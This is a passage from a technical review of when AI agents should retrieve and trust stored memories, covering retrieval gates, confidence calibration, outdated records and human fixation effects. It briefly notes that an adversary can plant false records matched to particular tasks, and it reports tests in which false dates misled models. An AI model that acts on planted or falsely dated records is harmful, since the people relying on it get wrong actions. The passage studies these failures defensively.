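Researchers built gates of this kind for question answering before agents had memory banks. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early one that used the popularity of a question's subject instead of the model's confidence. The gate retrieved text only when the subject was less popular. Training data usually contains a lot about a famous person and little about an obscure one, so popularity is a proxy for what the model has learned.

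FLARE (2023) monitors the model's confidence during generation. According to *L-RAG* (2026), when the probability of the generated tokens drops below a threshold, FLARE retrieves text, rewrites the uncertain passage and continues generating. FLARE needs no training and can search several times within one answer.

Self-RAG, also from 2023, builds the retrieval decision into the model by training it to produce special markers, called reflection tokens, as it generates text. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists markers for whether to retrieve, whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and whether the answer is useful. Developers can't add this to a model they can't train.

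Corrective retrieval (CRAG, 2024) acts after the search. According to *BELIEFRAG* (2026), it assesses the retrieved evidence and, if the evidence is poor, prunes it, rewrites the query and searches again. Of these gates, it is the closest to memory abstention because it can discard text that a search has already found, though it usually responds to bad evidence by searching for better evidence.

Adaptive-RAG, from the same year, uses a small trained classifier to predict how complex a question is before any retrieval. Depending on the prediction, the system answers without retrieval, searches once, or searches repeatedly.

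### Whether these gates beat simple measures of uncertainty

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight published gates with 27 plain uncertainty measures in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, using Llama-3.1-8B and six sets of 500 questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. Questions in the last three sets need facts from several documents. With mean entropy, one of the plain measures, the system retrieves once if the model's predictions are too spread out on average across its draft answer.

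| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | FLARE | Adaptive-RAG | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

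On the simpler questions, mean entropy did at least as well as the published gates FLARE and Adaptive-RAG, and it averaged at most two model calls per question, compared with up to five for the other two. It also better predicted whether the model could answer correctly without retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for FLARE.

Adaptive-RAG was ahead by 7.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 points on MuSiQue, so the paper's description of performance on the harder questions as comparable is generous. The mean-entropy method retrieved for at least 93% of the questions in the last three sets, so it rarely skipped retrieval there, and Adaptive-RAG's lead probably comes from being able to search more than once. The comparison didn't include Self-RAG or CRAG.

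Dong and colleagues set a tougher standard by comparing a confidence gate on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with the best policy that ignores the question, such as always reading two passages. Both had the same limit on the average number of passages per question. With a limit of half a passage, the gate did better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a limit of one or more, it gained substantially only on the Wikipedia index, where the largest gain was 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. In that setting, reading five passages corrected 14.7% of answers and turned 13.2% from right to wrong, so choosing well when to retrieve could make a real difference. In the cleaner pools, retrieval turned at most 3.7% from right to wrong.

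Confidence was useful for deciding whether to read a first passage, but little better than chance for deciding between one passage and five. The gate could also take more time than it saved. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B took about 107 milliseconds to draft an answer without retrieval, and 132 to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. Across the seven settings, a gate choosing between no passage and one would have had to skip retrieval on 73% to 96% of questions to break even on time.

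A bank full of look-alike records is more like the Wikipedia index than the clean pools, because it can both rescue and spoil many tasks. But confidence is harder to use with agents than with single questions, because an agent's task takes many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Even if confidence is calibrated at each step, the chance of completing the whole task also depends on whether errors occur together. An agent that is 95% confident at each of ten steps, and right 95% of the time at each, gets through all ten about 60% of the time if its errors are independent and 95% of the time if they always occur together.

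### Retrieved text can raise confidence in a wrong answer

A gate that compares a model's confidence before and after it reads a record works only if a misleading record makes the model less sure. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested whether this happens in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, which sets out five conditions that a sensible measure of uncertainty should meet. Under one of them, uncertainty should rise when a model that correctly names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium reads some text and switches to Wembley. Existing methods met only two of the five conditions and violated the other three in most cases, so they couldn't reliably indicate whether an answer given with retrieved text was correct.

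In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with stated confidence. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supported the right answer, along with two others. When the extra passages were unhelpful, the models became more confident on average. When those passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about as high as before but predicted much less reliably whether the answer was right.

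*Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model how confident it was in partial solutions, with and without extra context in the prompt. On average, the model gave the same partial solution a higher score when the extra context was there. Extra context might also raise confidence by changing how a model reasons, but this test held the reasoning fixed.

Sampling several answers doesn't solve this problem. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that misleading context often made models give consistently wrong answers, so the samples would mostly have agreed.

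*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of about 7 billion parameters and found that calibration depended on whether the retrieved passages held the answer. It measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, where lower is better. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, the score on one set of English questions was 0.127 with no passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 when one of the ten held the answer. Confidence was most misleading when all the passages were irrelevant, which is when an agent most needs to ignore its records.

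Training can reduce the overconfidence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judged each passage, then answered and stated its confidence. ECE improved by 10.9% on the kind of question used in training and by 8.0% on other kinds.

### Sufficient context and selective answering

Another approach is to examine the retrieved text directly instead of inferring its quality from the model's confidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Given one example and no correct answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

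Retrieval made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that change is appropriate, since the retrieved text answered some of the questions. But every model also gave wrong answers instead of declining in many cases where the retrieved text was insufficient.

Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose correct answers, because the leading models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the text supplied one missing piece. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's own confidence. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a threshold, which a developer can adjust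 to trade coverage, the share of questions answered, against accuracy on those questions. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage. The label did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue, where the model was rarely right.

A record can be sufficient without being applicable. The definition of sufficiency deliberately allows a context that supports a wrong answer. The locked-database record could therefore count as sufficient for the stale migration, because it contains a complete and plausible fix for the error in the log. An insufficient record can also be useful, like the note about which file held an earlier bug. The idea of combining evidence about the text with evidence about the model does carry over to memory.

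### TAG: comparing the agent's answer with and without memory

Lu, Qian and colleagues (2026) apply several of these ideas to memory in *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use*. Their system, TAG, leaves the model's weights alone and decides whether a record should override what the agent was going to do anyway:

1. The model proposes an action or answer without memory. TAG takes the average log-probability of its tokens as the confidence, *c*. If *c* is above a threshold τ, the agent goes ahead and never consults memory.
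2. If *c* is at or below τ, TAG retrieves records and the model makes a second proposal, with confidence *c*′.
3. TAG accepts the second proposal only if *c*′ ≥ *c* + *m*, where *m* is a fixed margin, and only if the proposal passes simple checks, for instance that the action is valid.
4. Otherwise, TAG rolls back to the first proposal.
5. During tuning, TAG tracks whether each record helps or hurts and retires those that are reliably harmful. It then freezes the bank and the thresholds before the final test.

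An agent that can't undo its actions can still use TAG, because TAG chooses between two proposals before the agent carries out either.

Lu and colleagues tested TAG on arithmetic problems, using the very small model Qwen3-0.6B and a bank of general rules and worked examples. In the retry condition, the model made a second attempt without memory. The last column shows what TAG would have scored if it had accepted only the proposals that helped.

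| Problems | No memory | Retry | TAG | Perfect acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 74.0 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| ASDiv | 77.5 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 87.8 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 92.8 |

The gains on SVAMP and ASDiv are well beyond chance, but the gain on MultiArith is not. The flat retry result is meant to show that not just any second attempt would have helped. It is a weak control on ASDiv, where the confidence interval for the difference has zero width. This implies that the retry didn't change the result on any problem, as if the model had repeated itself. A better comparison took the majority answer from three varied attempts and scored 73.8% on SVAMP and 78.5% on ASDiv, so the extra computation doesn't explain TAG's gains.

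It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the gate and how much from the records. In one comparison, always using memory scored 72.3% on SVAMP, below the model on its own. In another setting in the same paper, a retrieval-only version scored 80.0% on SVAMP and 82.5% on ASDiv, which would mean the gate added 1.0 and 2.7 points.

The acceptance test was most valuable on MultiArith. In a separate set of runs, consulting memory whenever confidence was low, and always taking the new answer, cut accuracy by 8.9 points. Adding the confidence comparison brought accuracy back to 92.6%, slightly higher than without memory. The comparison works only if *c*′ is higher when memory helps. For rules, *c*′ separated helpful from harmful changes with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85. For worked examples on MultiArith, the AUROC was 0.47, about the same as chance. One possible reason is that a model copying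 the steps of an example becomes confident whether or not the example fits. The margin *m* offers some protection, but a record that inflates confidence by more than *m* will still pass.

Gains with agents were smaller. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, TAG raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B by 1.44 points over 900 tasks, with memory helping on 14 and hurting on 1. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, success rose by only 0.17 points. A policy with no gate, which retrieved records up to twice per task, gained 2.8 points on WebShop, with memory helping on 31 tasks and hurting on 7. Compared with this policy, TAG prevented six failures but gave up 17 successes, so it was the better choice only if a failure caused by memory is nearly three times as bad as a missed success. Even a gate that blocked all seven harmful uses and kept every helpful one would have added only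 0.8 points to the ungated policy's gain.

Retirement is slow if it is to be reliable. TAG scores each use of a record between −1 and 1 and retires the record when

average score + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) < 0,

where *n* is the number of uses and δ sets how cautious the rule is. For a record averaging −0.3, with δ at 0.05, that takes 21 uses. But this formula suits scores that span a range of 1. For scores from −1 to 1, the inequality behind it calls for a margin twice as wide, which raises the number to 82. Many records will never come up that often. Retirement helped on SVAMP and did little on ASDiv, and Lu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the other steps.

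### Sending the hardest cases to memory

TAG and most of the earlier gates consult stored text when the model is unsure. REM's trigger, a failed check, is similar. But an agent tends to be unsure on unfamiliar tasks, which are also the least likely to have a good match in the bank. The agent then has little knowledge of its own to check a bad record against. In the household experiments by Hu, Long and Wang, logs that mixed in the wrong kind of task did the most harm on tasks the model couldn't solve alone.

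Evidence from question answering suggests the opposite. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a first passage was most likely to correct the answer, and least likely to make it wrong, on the questions answered least confidently. Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant passages lowered accuracy on questions the models knew well and raised it on some that they barely knew. This fits the break-even calculation, in which an agent that would probably fail anyway has little to lose by following a record, unless a wrong record does extra damage.

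When a wrong record could do serious damage, an agent's low confidence is a good reason to search its memory bank, but not to trust the records it retrieves.

Gates of this kind also fail when the agent is confident and wrong. An agent that knows a recipe well will write it without consulting memory, so it never retrieves the note about the user's allergy. TAG would skip the search at its first step. Warnings are often most valuable when the agent is confident, so software should search memory for them before any high-stakes action, however confident the model is.

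### Checking a 99% threshold

Suppose a developer wants an agent to act on a record only when it is at least 99% likely to apply, and needs evidence that the gate achieves this. If the gate's true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the developer needs 299 cases without a single error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases. A gate also has to be much better than 99% to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.1%, it would get through 299 cases without an error only 74% of the time.

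Only records that the gate lets through count towards the total. If one retrieved record in twenty clears the threshold, the developer has to collect about 6,000. The cases should also come from the kind of high-stakes action the threshold is meant to protect, which may be rare, and must be separate from the data used to choose the threshold. Smaller samples can be unreliable. Dong and colleagues used 400 labelled questions to pick a retrieval policy, and in their hardest setting the chosen policy was more than a point worse than the best fixed one in 56% of trials. A more cautious selection rule cut that to 10%.

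Lowering the required probability makes it easier to verify that the agent meets it. In the earlier example, a check that caught 95% of inapplicable records reduced the requirement from 0.99 to about 0.85. Verifying an error rate below 15% takes 19 error-free cases, and verifying that the check misses fewer than 5% of inapplicable records takes another 59. A developer can collect these 78 suitable cases far more easily than the 299 needed without the check.

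## New situations and outdated records

Testing a gate on past cases shows a developer how it behaves on tasks like those. A later task may be new in any of three ways:

- The agent has met nothing similar. For example, an agent that has only worked on Python databases has to configure a network router.
- The agent has met something similar, but a decisive feature differs. The stale migration that looks like a locked database is one example.
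- The world has changed since the agent stored the record. A user's weekly meeting used to be in Room A and is now in Room B, but the request to book the room reads exactly as before.

A similarity threshold works well for the router because no stored text resembles the request, so every score is low and the software withholds every record. The threshold can still fail if a record's wording is so general that it matches almost any task. It also fails if the system lowers it to zero when it finds nothing, as MemOS did in Chen and colleagues' setup.

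The threshold can easily miss a decisive difference, because a similarity score reflects the whole text and the difference may be a single fact. Suppose a crude embedding counts words, and two logs each contain 200 words, none repeated, and differ in only one. Their cosine similarity is 199/200, or 0.995. Neural embeddings capture meaning better, but they don't indicate which word determines the fix. This is an extreme case of partial overlap, which is where Tang and colleagues found that memory did the most harm.

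In the meeting room case, a stricter threshold can make matters worse by keeping the old record and discarding the evidence that it's outdated. The old record may match the request perfectly, while the evidence is in a differently worded record, such as a message about building work in Room A. If nobody has told the agent about the move, the memory bank doesn't contain any evidence of the change, and the agent has to check the calendar.

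### How familiar solutions block better ones in people

People also carry old solutions over to problems that need new ones. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave volunteers a series of puzzles about measuring water with three jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine of them. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the goal is 100. It can be solved by filling the 127-quart jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 quarts. The same method solves the next few puzzles.

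The next puzzle has jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a goal of 20. The old method still works, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. In a later puzzle, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the goal is 25. The old method gives 42, and only the simple method, 28 − 3, works.

More than 80% of the volunteers missed the simple method when both methods worked (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, *Inflexibility of experts*, 2008). When only the simple method worked, 64% failed to solve the puzzle, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the introductory puzzles. Crooks and McNeil, psychologists at the University of Notre Dame, later varied the number of practice puzzles from 0 to 40 and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased. When Luchins warned volunteers "Don't be blind," more than half found a simpler solution (Futility Closet, *The Einstellung Effect*, 2022).

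Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in chess experts. They showed players a position where they could force a win with either the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that good players know well, or a less familiar mate in three. They asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. All six Grand Masters found the three-move mate, but only three of the six International Masters, two of the 11 Masters and none of the 11 Candidate Masters did. When the researchers moved one bishop to rule out the smothered mate, every player who had missed the shorter mate found it.

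They also gave the altered position to weaker players, to estimate how much the familiar solution had hindered the experts. When the smothered mate was available, 18% of Masters found the shorter win, compared with 13% of players about three standard deviations weaker when it was not. The groups were small, but comparisons at other skill levels showed a similar gap.

The experts who failed had kept looking after they found the first solution. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), by the same researchers, reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters on this problem. The players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The effect also persisted when the familiar solution no longer worked. Players who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds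 to solve the altered version, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who hadn't.

People can reject a familiar move when it is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The smothered mate was harder to resist because it won the game, so the players had no reason to doubt it.

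These experiments are only an analogy for language models, but they suggest that removing a misleading solution can work when an instruction to look for another one does not. The chess players already had that instruction. The analogy is weaker for skill, because the strongest chess players were the least affected, while in the REM experiments a related record seemed to hurt the two strongest Claude models and help the weaker ones.

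### A network that learns when to remember

Another source of ideas is *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* (Lu, Hasson and colleagues, 2022), which simulates how the brain decides when to recall a past episode. In the simulation, a small neural network learns to predict what happens next in an event. Each event has 16 steps with four possible outcomes each, and features of the situation determine the outcomes. For example, the weather might determine whether a barista is happy. The network observes one feature per step, in random order. It receives a reward for a correct prediction, a penalty for a wrong one, and nothing for answering "don't know".

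The network carries information from step to step and can retrieve snapshots of earlier events. A gate controls how strongly those snapshots become active, and the network learns when to open it. In the main test, the network processed the first half of an event and later the second half. Its memory held one snapshot from the first half and one from an unrelated event, which would mislead the network if retrieved.

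The network opened the gate when it lacked the information it needed and kept it more closed when it already had it. This is sensible because a wrong snapshot could overwrite information already in the network. The network also retrieved less readily when its training included many similar events. When the researchers gave it a signal of whether the situation had occurred before, it learned to retrieve more in familiar situations and less in unfamiliar ones.

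Raising the penalty for mistakes made the network wait longer before retrieving a snapshot. Waiting let it observe more features to tell the right snapshot from the wrong one, but it also meant missing some early predictions. After an interruption that cleared its short-term memory, the network answered "don't know" 15.8% of the time at the highest penalty and 0.3% of the time with no penalty.

Storing extra snapshots halfway through each event made predictions worse. Early in the second half, these incomplete snapshots matched the current state better than the complete ones, so the network retrieved them instead. They also held fewer features, which made events easier to confuse with one another.

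An agent that searches its memory bank as soon as it receives a request is like the network at the start of an event. If it first checks the database's migration version, it can search using the fact that distinguishes a stale migration from a locked database. The simulation didn't test outdated records, though, because the features of a situation never changed between the two halves of an event.

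### Comparing the old situation with the present one

A model that sees both the old situation and the present one might notice a decisive difference that a similarity score misses. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, built an agent that makes this comparison, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each record contains a piece of advice and the state in which the agent learned it. The agent works as follows:

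1. The model decides whether to search memory. If it does, it receives the three closest records.
2. It compares each record's original state with the current one and writes guidance adapted to the present. If no record applies, it returns an empty result.
3. It acts on the guidance or, after an empty result, on its own reasoning.

In one household task, the agent had just cooled a cup and had to put it on a side table. It retrieved a record from a task that involved putting credit cards on a coffee table. The model kept the general idea of taking a prepared object straight to its destination, but replaced the card and coffee table with the cup and side table.

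Wu and colleagues trained the model by rewarding it when it completed a task. The table shows success rates in percent on the simulated household ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Same training without memory | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| Training and test with unedited records | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| MemHarness | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| MemHarness, unedited records at test | 79.6 | 74.6 |
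| MemHarness, no memory at test | 83.0 | 73.6 |

MemHarness beat the same training without memory by 8.8 points on ALFWorld. When the researchers switched memory off for the test, 6.6 of those points remained, so most of the gain came from what the model learned during training, a benefit Wu and colleagues also point out. Using memory during the test added the other 2.2 points. Unedited records lowered success by 3.4 points compared with no memory, so adapting or rejecting records seems to have prevented some harm.

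Even the 2.2 points are uncertain. The paper gives identical results for the agent without memory on the ordinary ALFWorld test and on a version with unfamiliar rooms, in all six task categories, so the ordinary comparison may mix results from two sets of tasks. In the unfamiliar rooms, MemHarness scored 85.9% with memory and 83.0% without. The percentages fit a test of about 140 tasks, which would make the difference only a few tasks.

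Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model responds to decisive facts. They took situations where a record applied and had GPT-5.1 change one fact so that the record no longer did. One record advised looking on open surfaces if the cabinets and drawers didn't contain a mug. The agent had originally opened an empty drawer, but the edit put a mug in it, and the model correctly rejected the advice and took the mug. Another record advised buying an item once it met all the requirements. The model rejected that advice when the price of a T-shirt changed from $19.99 to $59.99, above the user's limit of $50.

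These examples are not typical. Across 1,000 ALFWorld cases, the edit raised the rejection rate only from 0.6% to 6.4%. The model left the advice unchanged in 37.3% of the edited cases and rewrote it in 56.3%. Some of those rewrites may have accounted for the change, but the test didn't measure whether they were correct. On WebShop, rejections rose from 72.1% to 78.8%, so the model rejected most records whether or not they applied. In both environments, the model's general tendency to accept or reject records mattered much more than the decisive fact.

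Another test replaced or removed the original state stored with each record. The agent succeeded on 85.2% of ALFWorld tasks with the correct state, 84.3% with a state from a random record, and 80.0% with no state. Rejections rose from 8.7% to 13.3% with the random state, which shows that the model takes the state into account. But if success depended heavily on comparing the stored state with the current situation, a wrong state should have lowered the success rate much more. The model may have done worse with no state because it always had some text in that position during training.

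Rewriting can also remove a useful warning. In one shopping case, the record included advice to check product titles and features carefully before clicking. The model turned this into a recommendation for a specific shoe, described as seeming to meet a long list of requirements, including memory foam and a rubber sole. The excerpt of the search results that Wu and colleagues reproduce includes only the shoe's name and price range.

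### Detailed and general records when the task changes

The harm from a decisive difference also depends on what the new task requires. In the household experiments by Hu and colleagues, logs of putting objects away hurt an agent that then had to clean the objects before putting them away, while short general lessons helped. They found the same pattern in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, where the agent first learned to go to objects, pick them up or open doors, and then had to find particular objects. Including the earlier experience as logs lowered success from 53.5% to 46.0%, while including it as lessons raised success from 46.0% to 55.0%.

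Reversing the order of the tasks mostly removed the harm. Logs of cleaning tasks lowered success on simple placement tasks by only 0.5 percentage points, and in BabyAI the earlier logs raised success by 7 points. A log with an unnecessary cleaning step still shows how to pick up an object and put it down.

These comparisons are with a memory bank that holds only the right kind of task, which an agent in a new situation doesn't have. In the household, the agent succeeded 71.0% of the time with the mixed logs and 54% with no memory at all. In BabyAI, it succeeded 46.0% of the time with the mixed logs and 49% without memory. A log from a slightly different task can therefore be much better than nothing, even if it is worse than a log from the right task, so an agent shouldn't reject it just because something has changed.

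New experience can also make an agent worse at a task it learned earlier, even if the old records stay in the bank, because a search can return the new records instead. After the agent had learned the cleaning tasks, experience with simple placement lowered its success on cleaning by 5.5 points with logs and 3.5 with lessons. In the corresponding BabyAI test, success fell by 4 points with logs but rose by 3.5 with lessons. Each test set had about 100 tasks, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

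Hu and colleagues also tested whether an agent should search its records again as a task unfolds. When experience was mixed and each lesson was stored separately, repeated searches raised success on the cleaning tasks from 53.0% to 78.0%. In BabyAI, they lowered it slightly, from 47.0% to 45.5%. The cleaning result fits the idea that an agent can choose records better once it has seen more of the task, but the benefit depends on the environment.

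### When the world has changed

An outdated record is harder to recognise because it may once have been correct and may come from the right kind of task. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when later information implies that an earlier fact is obsolete. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that has both messages in memory should not suggest cycling to work that week.

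The benchmark has 400 such changes, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Half concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg. Each change comes with three requests. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute.

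The table shows the percentage of satisfactory responses, averaged over the two kinds of change. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
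| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro, the best of the models without a memory system, gave satisfactory responses in 55.2% of cases. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked directly, but often went along with a request that assumed the fact was still true. On direct questions, it scored 92% when the fact itself had changed and 69% when a change to a related fact had made it outdated. Newer models may do better.

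The results for LightMem show why similarity is a poor guide to whether a record is current. On direct questions, the old information was the top search result 88.2% of the time and the new information only 5.2% of the time. For example, a question about cycling resembles an old message about cycling more than a newer one about a broken leg. The new information appeared among the top 20 results in 77.5% of cases, but the system still answered incorrectly in 56.1% of those. When the request assumed the old fact, the system failed in 99.0% of cases where it had retrieved the new information.

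CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, tries to resolve the conflict before the user makes a request. When new information arrives, a model looks for older records the information might affect, including records about related parts of the user's life. It then keeps each one, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. When the user makes a request, the system treats only active records as current. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMEM did worse than Gemini-3.1-pro on ordinary requests, which are probably the most common in practice.

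Marking a record as unknown is sometimes the most accurate choice. In one STALE example, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot after days of dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An assistant with no other evidence would do better to ask. Stale records can also become true again. A record about cycling may be useful again once the user's injured leg heals, so marking it as out of date for now is better than deleting it.

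### Why dates and labels both help and mislead

A simpler way to handle outdated records is to attach a date and a source to each one and let the model judge. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested how models respond to this metadata. In their main test, the prompt contained a current, authoritative value, such as a calendar entry for Room B, and an old note with a different one, such as Room A. They ran 150 scenarios on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

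Four trap levels made the old note increasingly plausible, for instance by making it look newer than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the note, in percent.

| Model | Plain old note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19 | 48 | 43 | 63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 43 | 45 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 9 | 83 | 93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 94 | 100 |

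Every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time without a note, so the note caused these errors. The 8B model ignored a plainly outdated note but followed the note every time at the strongest trap level.

To separate the causes, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note in every combination. Dating the note later than the current evidence had the largest effect on the 8B model, which followed it 56 percentage points more often, compared with 26 points for the 0.6B model. Removing the heading that identified the text as notes raised the rate by 23 to 39 points, depending on the model. An official-sounding source raised it by only 11 to 14 points.

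A date just one day newer produced most of the effect. The larger models were better at reading the dates, which may be why they were more easily misled by false ones. Preferring the newest information is usually sensible, but a model that reads dates accurately will apply that rule even when a date is false.

Accurate metadata helped every model. In another comparison, the 8B model was right 41% of the time when it saw old and current information without markings. Adding the source and date of each item raised this to 95%, and removing the old item raised it to 100%. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 49%, 79% and 95%. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them follow the old information more often.

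These were small models reading fixed prompts, so they couldn't open the calendar themselves. The problem also isn't specific to memory. The three smaller models trusted the same wrong information more when it was presented as a document than when it was labelled as a memory. Letting a model reason first didn't help, but the researchers tested this only in scenarios with no current evidence, where the model had no way to tell that the note was out of date.

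A record can get a false date by accident. Suppose the meeting moves from Room A to Room B on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent rewrites an old note about Room A while tidying its memory. If the software stamps the note with Wednesday's date, the outdated information looks newer than the correction. A memory system should therefore keep separate dates for when somebody last confirmed a fact and when the agent last edited the record.

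Even an accurate date doesn't show whether a fact is still true, because some facts change much faster than others. As a rough model, suppose facts of a given kind change at a constant rate, and half of them have changed after a time *h*. The probability that a record of age *t* is still correct is then

*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

If *h* is one week for room bookings, a four-week-old booking has a 6% chance of being current. If *h* is three years for a user's employer, a four-week-old record has about a 98% chance of being current. An agent that needs 90% confidence before acting would have to check the booking again after about a day, but could rely on the employer record for more than five months.

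## Records that were false when stored: errors and planted memories

A record can also be wrong from the start. Suppose an agent facing a stale migration releases an old database connection, then upgrades the tables, and the error disappears. The upgrade fixed it, but if the agent records that releasing the connection did, the next stale migration will match a false record perfectly.

Comparing the old situation with the new one can't expose this kind of mistake. A record's advice has to be true as well as applicable, so

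P(advice is right) = P(record is true) × P(it applies, given that it is true).

Suppose 10% of the records in a bank are false but look as applicable as the true ones. Even an agent that judged applicability perfectly would get bad advice from a tenth of the records it accepted. An adversary can make this worse by writing false records to match particular tasks.

### How an agent regenerates its own mistakes

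Deleting a false rule may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent draws a rule from its logs, acts on it, logs what it did, and later draws a new rule from that log. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen wrongly concludes that it should search the cupboards for the microwave. Its next logs show it searching cupboards, and some of those runs succeed anyway. If a developer deletes the rule, the logs remain, and the model can infer the same rule from them again. They call this error reproduction. It differs from the error propagation that Xiong and colleagues found, in which the agent copied a flawed run directly.

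The evidence for the cycle is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld's household tasks. But a rule may look harmful because the agent retrieves it on harder tasks, and the agent may retrieve its descendants on harder tasks too.

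Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps logs and outcomes but never stores the rules drawn from them. For each task, a controller chooses one of four ways to use past runs. It can show the agent similar logs, or have a model extract action patterns from successes, work out a strategy from successes, or list mistakes to avoid from failures. The software discards this guidance after the task. To choose, the controller looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score of

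average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of past tasks it found and *n* is how many of them used that option. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, with a small deduction for extra model calls. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried.

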